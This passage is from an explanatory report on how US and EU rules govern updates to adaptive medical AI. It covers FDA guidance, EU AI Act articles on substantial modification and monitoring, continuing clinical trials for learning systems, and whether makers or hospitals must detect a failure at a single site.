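In January 2026, FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinicians' decisions. The agency had treated some tools as devices because they offered a single recommendation rather than a list of options. It still interprets the law the same way, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that it is extending enforcement discretion, which means it will choose not to enforce the requirements in some cases.

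Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes lighter oversight of tools whose reasoning clinicians can review. If a tool needs no authorisation, its maker needs no change plan either. A hospital that uses such a tool may be the only outside party checking its updates. Clinicians can question a single recommendation, but they are unlikely to notice from individual cases that a new version misses slightly more patients than the old one.

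Other rules are becoming stricter or more detailed. A new regulation on makers' quality systems, which took effect on 2 February 2026, adopts an international standard. Baumhardt explains that the standard requires makers to gather information after sale, look for trends and use what they find in design and risk management. This should help with updates, though a failure at one customer can go unnoticed in a trend across all of them.

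FDA has also drafted guidance on the whole life of an AI device. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the 2025 draft discusses monitoring plans to detect drift after release. The final version is on FDA's B-list, the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda. The agency separately took comments until 1 December 2025 on ways to measure AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a response, according to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*. FDA has not yet answered these questions in final guidance, though they matter more to patients at a new site than the format of a plan.

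### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include much medical AI, because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation. The ward software's six-monthly refits could qualify for this exemption, but using the software for children could not unless the original assessment had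 covered children.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe future changes, and treats FDA's plan as the most developed example outside the EU. A description such as "The model will retrain on new data" would settle almost nothing in advance. A useful description would state which data will be used, which parts of the model will change and which tests will be run, as an FDA plan should.

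Three other provisions bear directly on updates that fail to transfer:

- Article 10 requires training and test data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A provider that tested an update only in large city hospitals would have trouble justifying its use in rural clinics.
- Article 15 covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning. The provider must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.
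- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

Article 15 refers specifically to biased outputs, so its wording doesn't fit every feedback loop. In the earlier hospital example, the first model's predictions were correct, and successful treatment made the records misleading. A regulator would probably want the provider to deal with this too.

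Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that this regulation has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification". Makers manage changes mainly through their quality systems and the notified body, an organisation authorised to assess devices. A refit might therefore count as a substantial modification under the AI Act but not need the notified body's review under device law, or the reverse.

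The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Keeping a learning system inside a trial

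Change plans assume that testers can specify in advance what a good update looks like. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes studying adaptive medical AI in clinical trials that continue while the AI learns. It treats the model, its users and the workflow around it as a single changing system.

A continuing trial could measure whether patients do better, which AUROC and sensitivity can't. With random assignment, it would also compare patients treated during the same weeks, so a flu outbreak or a new drug would affect both groups. Patients treated without the system could serve as a hold-out set for retraining. The trial's rules could require a rollback if results became bad enough in one group or at one hospital.

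Consent is difficult because a patient would be agreeing to care influenced by a version that might not exist yet. Someone with sepsis may also be too ill to consent. Researchers could ask patients to accept a defined range of changes, much as FDA accepts one when it authorizes a plan, or they could assign whole hospitals, instead of individuals, to use the system or go without it. But patients at a hospital without the system would still miss a warning that might have saved them.

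A permanent trial also needs permanent staff to follow patients, check outcomes and decide when to stop. Large academic hospitals can probably afford this more easily than small ones. If only large academic hospitals take part, the trial will produce its best evidence about the hospitals that already have the most resources.

Attributing an effect to a particular version may be the hardest problem. Suppose a hospital system enrols 1,000 patients a month and randomly assigns half to the software, which updates itself monthly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 8%, the trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group, or more than six months of enrolment. By then it will have tested at least six versions. If five lowered the death rate by 3 percentage points and the sixth raised it by 3, the average would be a fall of 2 points, and the trial would count as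 a success even though the version then in use was harmful.

Researchers could instead assign patients randomly to the old or new version. This measures the effect of the update itself, and nobody goes without the software. But the difference between successive versions is usually smaller than the difference between having the software and not having it. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9.5% would take about 55,000 patients on each version, or roughly nine years of enrolment at this hospital system. A continuing trial is therefore better suited to judging a policy of frequent updates than to approving each one. Testers would still need quicker measures, such as missed cases in a silent run, to judge individual updates.

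### Who has to find a failure at one site

US and EU rules both make the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring a device after sale. FDA expects manufacturers to track safety and effectiveness as they install changes, and notes that monitoring may need to differ between global and local updates. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that uses an AI system also has duties as a "deployer". It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report serious incidents, and stop using the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

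This division leaves a gap because neither side has all the information:

| | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| What changed in the new version | Yes | Only what the maker discloses |
| Results at other sites | Yes, if those sites share data | Rarely |
| What happened to patients afterwards | Only if the hospital reports it | Yes, though often late or incomplete |
| Whether staff follow or ignore alerts | Partly, from usage records | Yes, if someone checks |
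| Local changes, such as new laboratory equipment | Usually not | Yes |

An average across hospitals can hide a failure at one of them. Suppose 100 hospitals each have 50 cases of deterioration in a quarter, and the ward software normally catches 80% of them. After an update, it catches only half at one hospital. The average across all hospitals falls from 80% to 79.7%, which the maker would probably ignore. The affected hospital catches 25 cases instead of the expected 40, a drop far too large to be chance. It would notice the drop if it compared alerts with outcomes, but its own data wouldn't show whether the update had also failed elsewhere.

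If each hospital has only 10 cases a quarter, a site that catches five of them might have a broken system or just bad luck. Even if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a result that poor at about three of the 100 hospitals. The maker could use results from all the sites to decide which to investigate first, but would need staff at those hospitals to find out what had happened.

In practice, hospitals often don't monitor how their AI models perform. A chief medical informatics officer told Owens and colleagues that about five years earlier, people "weren't monitoring anything". An expert in law and policy, also interviewed, contrasted a large academic health system, where people watch how models perform, with a community care centre in southern Idaho. "It's gonna break in the second place and we're not gonna notice," the expert said.

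Owens and colleagues suggest that some of this ignorance is strategic, since institutions aren't always liable for harms they can claim not to have known about. A rule that required hospitals to report failures but not to look for them would leave that incentive in place. Makers have a similar incentive, because discovering a failure could force a recall.

The maker should probably be responsible for detecting failures at each site, since it profits from the updates and is the only party that can compare all the results. Its contract could require each hospital to send outcomes and report changes such as new laboratory equipment. A hospital too small for a reliable quarterly check would need slower updates and a person to review missed cases one by one. It also needs the right to refuse an update and return to the previous version without waiting for the maker to agree that something is wrong.

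Responsibility becomes less clear when the hospital helps to refit the model. If the maker's software refits the model within an approved plan, the maker remains responsible for the method. But under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. For example, a hospital that retrained the ward software on children's records could become its legal provider and have to validate a model it didn't design.
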